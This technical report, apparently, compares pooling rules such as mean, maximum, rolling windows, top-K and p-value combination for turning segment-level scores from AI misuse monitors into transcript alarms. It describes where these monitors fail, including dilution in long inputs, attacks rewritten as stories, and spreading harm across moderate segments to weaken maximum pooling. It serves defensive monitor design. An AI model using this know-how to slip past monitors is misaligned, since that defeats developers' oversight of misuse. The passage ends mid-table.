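# Combining many weak segment-level monitor signals into reliable alarms

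## From segment scores to one alarm: the problem and its terms

An AI monitor checks a language model's inputs and outputs for signs of harm, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an attempt to switch off a security log. Developers run monitors on chatbot conversations and on the records of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The full record of one conversation or agent run is called a transcript. Transcripts can be very long, and monitors often score them piece by piece. Each scored piece is called a segment, and it can be a single token (a word or part of a word), a window of neighbouring tokens, a turn of the conversation, or one step of an agent. The monitor gives each segment a suspicion score, a number that is higher when harm is more likely.

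To decide whether to raise an alarm about a transcript, whoever runs the monitor must combine the suspicion scores of the transcript's segments into one number. The function that does this is called a pooling rule. Examples include taking the highest score and taking the average. The monitor raises an alarm when the pooled number exceeds a threshold. The choice of rule matters because harm can be concentrated in one glaring segment or spread faintly across hundreds, and a rule that detects one pattern can miss the other.

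### Kinds of monitor

The quickest monitor to set up is a prompted language model, which receives the text and instructions for judging it. A trained classifier takes more work because developers must train it on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A probe is a much smaller classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes at every token while producing its output.

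McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built all three and compared them on conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. For the prompted monitor, they gave a language model the conversation and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one low-stakes, and computed a score from the continuations' relative likelihood. For the trained classifier, they replaced a language model's next-token prediction layer with a classification layer and trained the whole network. Their probes used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and needed about a millionth as much computation to run as the language-model monitors, because the monitored model had already done nearly all of it. But with thresholds that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes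 ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Probes have since improved. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled segments of agent transcripts. With both thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments, and a prompted monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe was trained specifically for cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, so the result does not show whether probes are better monitors than language models in general.

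### Why monitors score segments

One reason is time. If a monitor waits for the complete output, a developer must either show the text at once and withdraw it if it turns out to be harmful, or hold everything back until the check is over. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *From Judgment to Interference*. Their monitor scored each token as the language model produced it, and matched the accuracy of full-output checks after seeing, on average, the first 18% of a response. Speed matters even more with agents, because a command that wipes a database does its damage before the transcript ends.

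Cost is another reason to use a small monitor that processes each segment only once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second language model of similar ability can double the bill. If a monitor rereads a 1,000-segment transcript from the start after each new segment, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 segments in all, instead of 1,000. Storing earlier computations for reuse removes much of this waste, but not all. A probe avoids rereading because it works on activations as they appear. When Alfano and colleagues gave their probe its own graphics processor, the monitored model's output slowed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

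Segment scores also locate the harm. Most of a harmful response can be harmless. In the dataset that Li and colleagues assembled, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were harmful in responses to harmful prompts that had been labelled harmful as a whole. A reviewer wants to know which sentences are harmful, and an automatic safeguard needs to intervene at the harmful request and stop once the model refuses. A probe that detects harmful transcripts well may still locate the harm poorly. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one on a label for every segment and the other on a single label per transcript. They measured detection at low false-positive rates, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. In a typical pair, the segment-trained probe scored 0.900 at identifying harmful requests, while the transcript-trained probe scored 0.641. On whole transcripts,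 the segment-trained probe scored slightly lower, at 0.947 against 0.958, so a developer who needs only the transcript-level decision loses a little performance by training on segments.

The remaining reason is that monitors recognise rare harmful content less well in long inputs. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) took hateful, offensive and toxic sentences from social-media datasets and scattered them among harmless ones, in inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. They asked three small open models of the 2024 generation (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to list the harmful sentences by number. When harmless sentences were added and the number of harmful ones stayed fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and more of the sentences they listed were harmless. The models were fairly good at estimating how many harmful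 sentences an input contained but much worse at identifying them. Because the sentences in each input were unrelated, the test isolates the effect of dilution but lacks the continuity of a real conversation.

Splitting the input into segments reduced missed harm but added false flags. Given one sentence at a time, LLaMA-3 caught 98% of the toxic sentences in one of the datasets, but its results imply that it also flagged about 30% of the non-toxic ones. The pooling rule receives these false flags as part of its input.

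Those models are now more than two years old, but long inputs are still a problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language-model monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, giving them a pair of transcripts and a rule to apply. Two monitors that were close to perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that could not have been predicted from their short-session results. Alfano and colleagues found that detection declined for both probes and prompted models as more text preceded a segment. They caution that the content of long and short transcripts differed, so length may not be the whole cause, and that only 29 of their transcripts reached 128,000 preceding tokens. In their tests each segment came with its preceding context, so splitting a transcript into segments does not solve the problem of long inputs if the monitor still processes everything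 that came before.

A monitor can miss some signals if it sees segments without the surrounding context. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise researchers to break long transcripts into smaller units, but note that some signals need the full context, such as an agent contradicting itself across a conversation. They kept transcripts whole when they built a refusal detector, because a model can refuse at first and comply later.

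### Benign scores and false alarms

Judging whether a score is high requires knowing how benign content scores. The distribution of a monitor's scores over benign segments is the null distribution. A segment's p-value is the probability that a benign segment would score at least as high. If one benign segment in a hundred scores 2.33 or more, a segment that scores 2.33 has a p-value of 0.01. The p-value is not the probability that the segment is benign, which also depends on how common harmful segments are. If one segment in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold at p = 0.01 produces about 100 false flags for every harmful segment it could catch.

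Pooled numbers also have null distributions and p-values. Their benign hypothesis, called the global null, is that every segment in the transcript is benign. Raising an alarm means rejecting the global null. The alarm need not identify which segments are not benign.

Two error rates are easy to confuse. The segment false-positive rate is the share of benign segments whose scores exceed the segment threshold. The transcript false-alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that raise an alarm at any point. The second rate is the one that affects users and reviewers, since a single false alarm can interrupt hours of legitimate work. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of harmful transcripts that raise an alarm.

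The two error rates drift apart as transcripts grow. Take a segment false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that any flagged segment raises an alarm. A benign segment stays below the threshold with probability 0.99. If the segments are independent, all n of them stay below it with probability 0.99^n, so the transcript false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.99^n.

If each benign segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a benign 10-segment transcript has just under a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. That chance passes 50% at 69 segments and reaches 63% at 100. At 1,000 segments it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, with an average of ten false flags per transcript. Reducing the transcript false-alarm rate to 1% at this length would require a segment false-positive rate of about 0.001%, or one benign segment in 100,000.

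The same gap appears in real transcripts, but it is smaller. At one threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.80% of the segments in wholly benign test transcripts and 5.44% of the transcripts themselves. They had chosen the threshold by counting flagged transcripts, which accounts for the compounding directly.

### Sparse, diluted and correlated

Harmful content is sparse when it occupies only a few segments. For example, a user might spend an afternoon with a coding assistant repairing an online shop's checkout page. Two hundred of the messages are ordinary, but one asks for a few extra lines of code that copy customers' card numbers to a private address.

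Harm is diluted when it is spread over many segments, each only slightly more suspicious than benign ones. Suppose someone asks a chatbot every week for help writing messages to an elderly aunt. The messages ask after her health, mention money a little too often, and mildly discourage her from talking to her bank. Any one of them could come from a caring nephew. The harm comes from the messages together, and a monitor that scores each one separately may give them all only slightly raised scores.

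Scores are correlated when they rise and fall together, in benign or harmful transcripts. A microbiologist who asks how to disinfect a laboratory after a spill names the same dangerous organism in message after message, and a monitor that reacts to the name scores all of those messages high for the same innocent reason. Those scores are much weaker evidence of harm than the same number of high scores with separate causes. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, identify this reaction to vocabulary as a systematic error of probes that score text as it streams, because expert discussions in biology and chemistry share their vocabulary with harmful requests and a few high-scoring tokens are enough to set off a false alarm.

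Alfano and colleagues' figures show some evidence of such clustering. Their published rates imply that the average benign transcript has about 13 scored segments. If false flags were independent, a rate of 0.80% per segment would flag about 10% of benign transcripts, almost double the 5.44% they measured. Benign transcripts with any false flags evidently have about two on average.

### A running example

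This report compares pooling rules using one numerical example, a transcript with 1,000 segments. That is short for a monitor that scores tokens, since the median test transcript of Alfano and colleagues had 19,200 tokens. Benign suspicion scores are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each pooling rule uses the threshold that gives it a transcript false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, so no rule can look better just by raising more alarms.

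There are three harmful transcripts to detect. In each, some segments have their scores shifted upwards by a fixed amount, and the others remain benign. The scores of harmful segments vary like benign scores, but around the shifted value. The last two columns of the table show how unusual a score at exactly that value would be.

| Harmful case | Segments shifted | Shift | p-value of a score at the shift | Scores at least that high expected among 1,000 benign segments |
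|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong segment | 1 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 |
| Twelve moderate segments | 12 | 2.8 | 0.0026 | 2.6 |
| 150 faint segments | 150 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 212 |

The highest of 1,000 benign scores is typically about 3.2. The strong segment usually scores well above that, but a typical moderate segment does not. The second transcript can instead be detected by counting scores of 2.8 or more. About half of its twelve shifted segments reach that level, so it has eight or nine such scores on average, compared with two or three in a benign transcript. This case is still sparse, with 1.2% of the segments harmful. The third transcript, with 150 faint segments, is the diluted case. Individually, these segments are hard to distinguish from benign ones, about a fifth of which score above 0.8, but the transcript contains the most added suspicion in total: 150 × 0.8 = 120, compared with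 33.6 for the moderate segments and 5 for the strong one.

Normality and independence are simplifying assumptions, which we later check against evidence from real monitors. The bunched false flags are already evidence against independence. Scores may also not be normal. The prompted monitors of Alfano and colleagues returned whole numbers from 0 to 100, and many segments received the same score. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of 3,846 benign validation transcripts, the probe flagged 38. Kimi K3, a prompted monitor, flagged only 23, because the next lower whole-number threshold would have flagged too many.

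## Mean, maximum and the rules between them

The two simplest pooling rules take the average of a transcript's suspicion scores or the highest of them. If s₁, …, sₙ are the scores of the n segments, then

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

The mean counts every segment equally, so faint evidence adds up, but one alarming segment among a thousand contributes only a thousandth of its score. The maximum is the highest segment score, so the alarming segment counts in full and the other 999 have no effect. Most rules that developers use on real monitors are compromises between the two.

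### Both rules on the running example

Dividing the sum of the scores by √n instead of n makes the mean easier to work with. With n fixed at 1,000, the same transcripts raise an alarm either way. When the transcript is benign, the scaled sum follows the standard normal distribution and exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%, so the threshold is 2.33.

Harmful segments raise this number by their total added suspicion divided by √1000, which is 31.6.

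- One strong segment adds 5 / 31.6 = 0.16. The random part must then exceed 2.33 − 0.16 = 2.17, which happens 1.5% of the time.
- Twelve moderate segments add 33.6 / 31.6 = 1.06. The random part must exceed 1.27, which happens 10% of the time.
- The 150 faint segments add 120 / 31.6 = 3.79. The random part only has to exceed −1.46, which happens 93% of the time.

For the maximum to have a 1% false-alarm rate at this length, only about one benign segment in 100,000 can score above the threshold, as worked out earlier. If scores are standard normal, that threshold is 4.26.

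The strong segment's score varies around 5, so it exceeds the threshold of 4.26 with probability 77%. A moderate segment exceeds the threshold only if its score is more than 1.46 above its usual value, which happens with probability 7.2%. All twelve moderate segments stay below the threshold with probability 0.928^12 = 0.41, so the maximum detects their transcript 59% of the time. A faint segment exceeds the threshold with probability 0.027%. Even with 150 faint segments and the 1% false-alarm rate that applies to every transcript, the detection rate is only 5%.

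The mean and the maximum are each close to useless on the kind of transcript that suits the other, and the gap between them widens as transcripts get longer. To give the mean an even chance of detection, the added suspicion must total about 74 in a 1,000-segment transcript and about 740 in a 100,000-segment one, because random variation in the sum grows with √n. To give the maximum an even chance, a single segment needs a shift of only 4.26 at 1,000 segments and 5.20 at 100,000. This is the main reason to prefer some kind of maximum when transcripts are long and the harm in them is brief.

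### Rules between the two

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which the weights grow exponentially with the scores:

pooled score = w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T)).

The number T is called the temperature. When T is very high, all weights are equal and the rule becomes the mean, while near zero the highest score gets all the weight and the rule becomes the maximum.

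Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but a second learned function of the activations sets the weights. A word can therefore have a high score but little effect on the average. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" raised the score of their attention probe, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

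In both rules the weights must add up to one, so every extra benign segment reduces the harmful one's weight. Softmax pooling therefore delays dilution but does not prevent it. At T = 1 in the running example, a segment that scores 5 has a raw weight of exp(5) = 148, and a benign segment has 1.65 on average. The strong segment receives about 8% of the total weight, about 80 times its share under the mean, but in a transcript of a million segments its share would be 0.009%.

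An exponential moving average works through the transcript in order and keeps a single running number:

mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0.

The pooled score is the highest value that m reaches. With α = 0.5, the newest segment has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. For benign scores, m varies as much as a plain average of (2 − α)/α segments, which is 3 segments at α = 0.5 and 19 at α = 0.1. A smaller α therefore has an effect similar to a wider window.

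The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every window of w consecutive segments and takes the highest average. Top-K pooling averages the K highest scores, wherever they occur. It equals the maximum when K = 1 and the mean when K = n, the number of segments.

The table gives detection rates for the running example. The top-12 figures come from a normal approximation. The window figures are bounds, because overlapping windows share most of their scores, which makes an exact calculation awkward. The window threshold is about 4.1, applied to each window's sum divided by √12.

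| Pooling rule | One strong segment | Twelve moderate segments | 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5% | 10% | 93% |
| Maximum | 77% | 59% | 5% |
| Average of the 12 highest | about 20% | about 90% | about 25% |
| Best window of 12, harmful segments adjacent | under 6% | over 99.9% | over 60% |
| Best window of 12, harmful segments evenly scattered | under 6% | under 10% | under 15% |

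Top-12 does so well on the twelve moderate segments because K equals the number of harmful segments, which a developer would not know in advance. If the whole pattern of harm were known, the likelihood ratio would give the best rule, but a monitor has to work on patterns that nobody has specified.

### Windows suit harm that comes in runs

Statisticians call the maximum over all windows a scan statistic. Epidemiologists use scan statistics to look for clusters of disease in time or space. The task here is similarly to look for any stretch of a long sequence where the scores are too high.

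The window width determines which runs of shifted scores the rule can detect. Suppose L consecutive segments each have their scores shifted by μ. A window of width w inside this run has a total shift of w·μ, and dividing by √w to allow for random variation gives a standardised shift of μ√w. Widening the window therefore helps until it covers the run. A wider window also includes benign segments, so its total shift stays at L·μ and its standardised shift, L·μ/√w, falls as w grows. The best width is w = L, where the standardised shift is μ√L.

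If the twelve moderate segments are adjacent, a window of twelve has a standardised shift of 2.8 × √12 = 9.7, far above its threshold. The same window reduces the shift from the lone strong segment from 5 to 5/√12 = 1.4 and usually misses it. It also misses the twelve moderate segments if they are far apart, since each window then contains only one of them. A window rule therefore depends on where the harm is as well as how much there is, while the mean, the maximum and top-K don't depend on the order of the segments.

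Windows suit monitors that score tokens, because a harmful sentence is a run of perhaps twenty or thirty tokens and there is little reason to expect only one of them to score high. Developers have used windows of 10, 16 and 40 tokens. The case for windows is weaker when each segment is a whole turn or agent step, because an agent can take one harmful step and return to ordinary work. If the length of a run is hard to guess, a monitor could scan with several window widths at once, but it would need a somewhat higher threshold.

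### The argument for the maximum

The argument for taking a maximum, over single segments or short windows, has three premises:

1. Harm occupies a small part of the transcript.
2. The monitor scores that part far above ordinary text.
3. Ordinary text rarely scores that high.

If all three conditions hold, averaging can only obscure a clear signal. The running example is built so that they hold for its strong segment, but with real monitors each can fail separately.

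The best evidence for concentrated harm comes from long inputs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic ran a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of the pooling rule. They trained linear probes on a Claude 3 model with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about building biological weapons. Training always used the mean over tokens. At test time, one version kept the mean and the other took the maximum of an exponential moving average with α = 0.5.

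They compared the probes with separate classifiers built from smaller language models, using log-space AUROC. This measure summarises the detection rate at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives the range below 1% as much weight as the range above it. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed about 0.6% of the protected model's computation. The moving-average probe scored between classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. Both probes were trained the same way, so the improvement came from the change at test time. The researchers attribute the mean probe's weakness to long inputs, where the dangerous content may be a tiny fraction of the text. They chose α = 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. The attackers whose prompts they used were not trying to evade these probes.

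Kramár and colleagues ran a much harsher test of long inputs, for which they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. To make long attacks, they surrounded harmful requests with code from public repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built 812 long benign inputs in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, none of which was long. They also used validation data to choose the thresholds, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

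Their maximum probe, MultiMax, has several "heads", each a separate learned scoring vector. Each head takes its own maximum over all tokens, and the probe adds up these maximums. Their rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and then takes the maximum over windows.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
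| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum, standard version | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean probe missed nearly everything, and the attention probe did little better, as expected if its weights must be shared among a million tokens. The maximum probes missed almost nothing, but the 20-head version flagged four out of five harmless inputs. The rolling-window probe kept both errors low and was selected for further experiments. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, so its 3.03% miss rate would be only seven misses.

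Part of this pattern comes from the thresholds and would appear even with perfect scores. Suppose a developer sets the threshold for the maximum so that 1% of benign transcripts with 1,000 independent segments raise an alarm. On transcripts of 900,000 segments, the same threshold gives 900 times as many chances for a high score, and 99.99% of benign transcripts raise an alarm. The plain mean has the opposite problem. Its threshold at 1,000 segments would be 0.074. Over 900,000 segments, the average of benign scores varies by only about 0.001, and a hundred harmful tokens with a shift of 5 each would raise it by less than 0.001, so no alarm sounds. The running example avoids this problem because each rule's threshold is set for the length of the transcript. Kramár and colleagues compared the probes as a developer would have deployed them, with thresholds carried over from short prompts, so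 their table shows how well each combination of rule and threshold transfers to long inputs.

Attention pooling can also handle long inputs if its training data includes them. Trained this way, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks, with 1.17% false positives. But training became 22 times as expensive, because the activations for million-token inputs do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling window achieved a similar result without the added expense.

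Another result in favour of the maximum came from an automated search. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to generate about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. Both designs they chose for further testing used something like MultiMax. The final one missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long benign inputs. Across all their tests, they found no statistically significant difference between it and the rolling-window probe.

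Harm is less concentrated in other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues compared mean, maximum, softmax, attention and rolling-window pooling on conversations that were high-stakes or low-stakes. Attention, softmax and mean did best overall. The maximum and the 40-token rolling window came close to them only on one dataset of conversations between doctors and patients. The paper's explanation is that whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. The conversations were also short, about 300 tokens on average according to He and colleagues, so there was little other text to dilute a signal. Even so, unrelated text could weaken the signal for their attention probe. Its score for a request for instructions on harassing people in the street fell when the request came after one for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

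The second premise, that the monitor reacts strongly to harm, depends on how openly the harm is expressed. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.58% of plain short attacks, but 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Dilution probably doesn't explain the difference, because these prompts are short too. The disguise lowers the scores themselves, and therefore their maximum. An attacker who can turn one strong segment into several moderate ones moves the transcript from the first column of the running example to the second, where the maximum is weaker and top-K would do better.

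### Why benign text produces high scores

The third premise, that benign text rarely scores high, is the weakest. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and that removing the word "emergency" changed the classification. In the Gemini study, the linear probe with a moving average and maximum flagged 75.41% of benign conversations about computer security, while a linear probe with the mean flagged 8.20%. But the mean probe missed 63.32% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 5.41% for the moving-average probe.

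Technical terms that appear in both harmless and harmful requests cause the same kind of spike. He et al. give the example of a novelist who asks whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too much like a real disease. A probe that relies on its highest scores flags the message, although the rest of the text makes its harmless purpose obvious.

The usual remedy is to smooth scores over neighbouring tokens. If one disease name scores 8 and the fifteen tokens around it score 0, a 16-token average is 0.5. If sixteen consecutive tokens score 3 each, the average is 3. Smoothing therefore ranks the second passage above the first, which is the reverse of their ranking by maximum.

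Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this smoothing to train the probe, which guards Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they replace each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens. Once the probe is deployed, they use an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

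They also change how the probe learns from its labels. Each label applies to a whole exchange between user and model, but the probe must score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless question about chemistry, but only one then turns to nerve agents. If every token counts equally in training, the probe sees the same opening labelled harmful once and harmless once, and learns to give it a 50% probability of harm. To avoid this, they weight each token's training error by exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed score and τ a temperature, and then scale the weights to add up to one. Harmless openings have low scores, so they hardly count. In a benign exchange, the most suspicious passage gets the most weight, so training heavily penalises the spikes that would cause false alarms.

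They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most. They shortened the test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result does not extend to inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

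### Requiring several high windows

He and colleagues argue that this training method still concentrates on too few tokens. The exponential weights behave much like a maximum, so a probe can do well in training by recognising a few dangerous-sounding words. They propose two changes.

The first is top-K pooling over windows. During training, the score of an exchange is the average of its eight highest 16-token windows:

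exchange score = (sum of the K highest window averages) / K, with K = 8.

With top-K pooling, one high window is no longer enough to give an exchange a high score, whether the exchange is benign or harmful. But the formula starts a new window at every token, so neighbouring windows overlap. A single extreme token lies inside sixteen windows and can fill all eight places. Top-K pooling reduces that token's influence, because each window average includes only a sixteenth of its score, but it does not guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence.

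The second change addresses what remains of these spikes. The authors add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the window scores vary widely within an exchange. They give each window a weight p = σ(z/2), where z is its average score and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so that high-scoring windows count for more. The penalty is the weighted variance:

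penalty = Σ p·(z − μ)² / Σ p, where μ is the weighted mean of the window scores.

A benign exchange with one sharp peak receives a large penalty, so the probe learns to flatten the peak. The penalty applies only to benign exchanges. In a harmful exchange, an early request and a much later elaboration can both be real evidence with harmless text between them, and penalising that unevenness mostly made detection worse.

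Both changes affect training only. When running, the probe uses a moving average with α = 0.1, which has the memory of a 19-segment window. Faster averages, with α from 0.3 to 0.7, did steadily worse.

The gains on biology were large. With Llama-3.1-8B as the monitored model, the training method of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reached a log-space AUROC of 65.35%. Top-K pooling raised this to 78.83%, and the variance penalty to 82.15%, so most of the improvement came from top-K. He and colleagues also report that the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55%. They do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. It is probably the difference in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC printed beside it is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35.

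The gain on chemistry was much smaller, from 78.93% to 81.68%, and the new method's results had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points across training runs. Setting K to eight windows worked better than four, which let isolated spikes influence the score more, and better than sixteen, which included windows with no useful evidence. This is the same trade-off as in the running example, where averaging the twelve highest scores works best when about twelve segments are harmful.

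Technical vocabulary remained a problem. One test set contained 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, each with one of 64 words associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on it than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did a fine-tuned language model that classified the whole exchange. Most of the probes, including the new one, also flagged players asking for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. Smoothing cannot prevent these false alarms, because the suspicious language in these conversations continues over many windows and the smoothed rule is designed to detect a run of high scores.

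### No rule wins on every dataset

The rolling-window probe did very well in the Gemini study but was among the weaker probes in tests by He and colleagues. On a set of realistic biology conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B, it reached a log-space AUROC of 19.58%, compared with 53.53% for softmax pooling and 68.29% for their own method. Their method had no general advantage on the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. With the same model, softmax was best on three of the six datasets, and attention, the mean and the new method were best on one each. Outside cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes performed best, level with the AlphaEvolve designs, when the training and test data came from the same source.

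Pooling also matters for monitors that look for failure instead of harm. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored each step of an agent's run by how far the model's activations were from those in successful runs. They chose the maximum over steps in advance, then compared it with the mean, the average of the three highest-scoring steps and the last step alone. They measured AUROC, the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance.

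The maximum was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets. Its clearest win was on simulated customer-service tasks, where it scored 0.810, against 0.725 for the three highest steps and 0.651 for the mean. In most failures there, the agent gave up, and this usually showed in one step. On arithmetic problems, a mistake tended to disturb several steps slightly, and pooling a few of them worked better; with the Qwen-32B model, the three highest steps scored 0.853 and the maximum 0.809. But the results did not divide cleanly between agent tasks and reasoning tasks. The maximum also won on one set of financial reasoning problems, and the three highest steps were slightly ahead on an agent dataset with only 11 successful runs. On one set of retail tasks, all four rules scored below 0.5; pooling cannot help when the step scores fail to separate good runs from bad ones.

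The maximum worked better than the mean for detecting hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, when answers were short. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained a small network to turn each token's activations into 256 features. They took the maximum of each feature over all tokens and added up these maxima with learned weights. The design resembles MultiMax because different features can take their highest values from different parts of the answer. On short answers, averaging 6 to 35 tokens, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Each model's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points of AUROC.

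The maximum's advantage did not grow with longer answers, as it should have if dilution were the whole explanation. On answers with a median length of about 740 tokens, the maximum scored higher with one model, at 0.783 against 0.759, and tied with the other at 0.739. This may be because a long answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of the checked names and facts in it were unsupported, so the errors in these answers are rarely confined to one place.

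The maximum works best on scores or features that training has already tied to what the monitor is meant to detect. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw activations first and applied the network afterwards, the maximum lost to the mean in nine of the twelve short-answer settings. With Llama-3.3-70B on trivia questions, the maximum's AUROC was 0.880 when pooling came first and 0.937 when the network came first, while the mean's hardly changed. A large value in a raw activation can mean many things, and taking the maximum of each activation separately mixes values from unrelated tokens before the network processes them.

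## Combining p-values: Fisher, Stouffer, the smallest p-value and heavy-tailed averages

Taking a mean or a maximum assumes that equal scores are equally suspicious wherever they occur, which is often untrue of real monitors. A probe's scores may range from −10 to 10 and a prompted monitor's from 0 to 100, and a single monitor may score program output higher than chat for reasons unrelated to harm. Converting each score to a p-value before pooling removes these differences. Statisticians have combined p-values from separate experiments since the 1930s, so the methods are well understood.

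### Turning a score into a p-value

The conversion needs a calibration set of m benign segments. The p-value of a new segment is its rank among them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1).

If m is 9,999 and 24 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (24 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0025. The added 1 counts the new segment itself. If that segment is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its p-value is equally likely to be 1/(m + 1), 2/(m + 1) and so on up to 1, whatever the distribution of the raw scores. Statisticians call these conformal p-values.

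A developer can rank user messages against benign user messages and program output against benign program output, so that a p-value of 0.01 means the same for both. The same method works across monitors. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) used it to combine detectors that flag inputs unlike a model's training data, because the detectors' raw scores had no common unit. But a p-value only measures how unusual a score is for benign content. A p-value of 0.01 from a good monitor is stronger evidence of harm than the same p-value from a poor one, so a developer who knows which monitor is better may want to give it more weight.

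With m calibration segments, no p-value can be lower than 1/(m + 1), which is a serious limit for long transcripts. For a 1% false-alarm rate over 1,000 segments, the alarm threshold on the smallest p-value has to be about 0.00001, which requires roughly 100,000 calibration segments. With only 9,999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001. A benign transcript of 1,000 segments then has a 9% chance of containing a score higher than the whole calibration set, which would trigger a false alarm even at the strictest possible threshold.

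The p-values in a transcript also share one calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, all the p-values will be too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated the effect on Fisher's rule, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Their formula implies that with 1,000 calibration segments and a 1,000-segment transcript, a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% becomes 5%. Ten times as much calibration data reduces it to 1.3%. The 1.3% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a tenth of them would still give a rate above 2.7%. Bates and colleagues also derive a corrected threshold. The calculations below assume that the null distribution is known exactly.

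### Five rules

The last column of the table gives the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate in the running example. Each z-score zᵢ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability pᵢ. Logarithms are natural.

| Rule | Pooled number | Null distribution, independent segments | Alarm at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | −2 × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) | Chi-squared with 2n degrees of freedom | Above 2,150 |
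| Stouffer | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / √n | Standard normal | Above 2.33 |
| Smallest p-value | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | At or below t with probability 1 − (1 − t)^n | Below 0.00001005 |
| Cauchy | Average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π) | Standard Cauchy | Above 31.8 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ) | Its inverse approximately follows a Landau distribution | Below 0.0090 |

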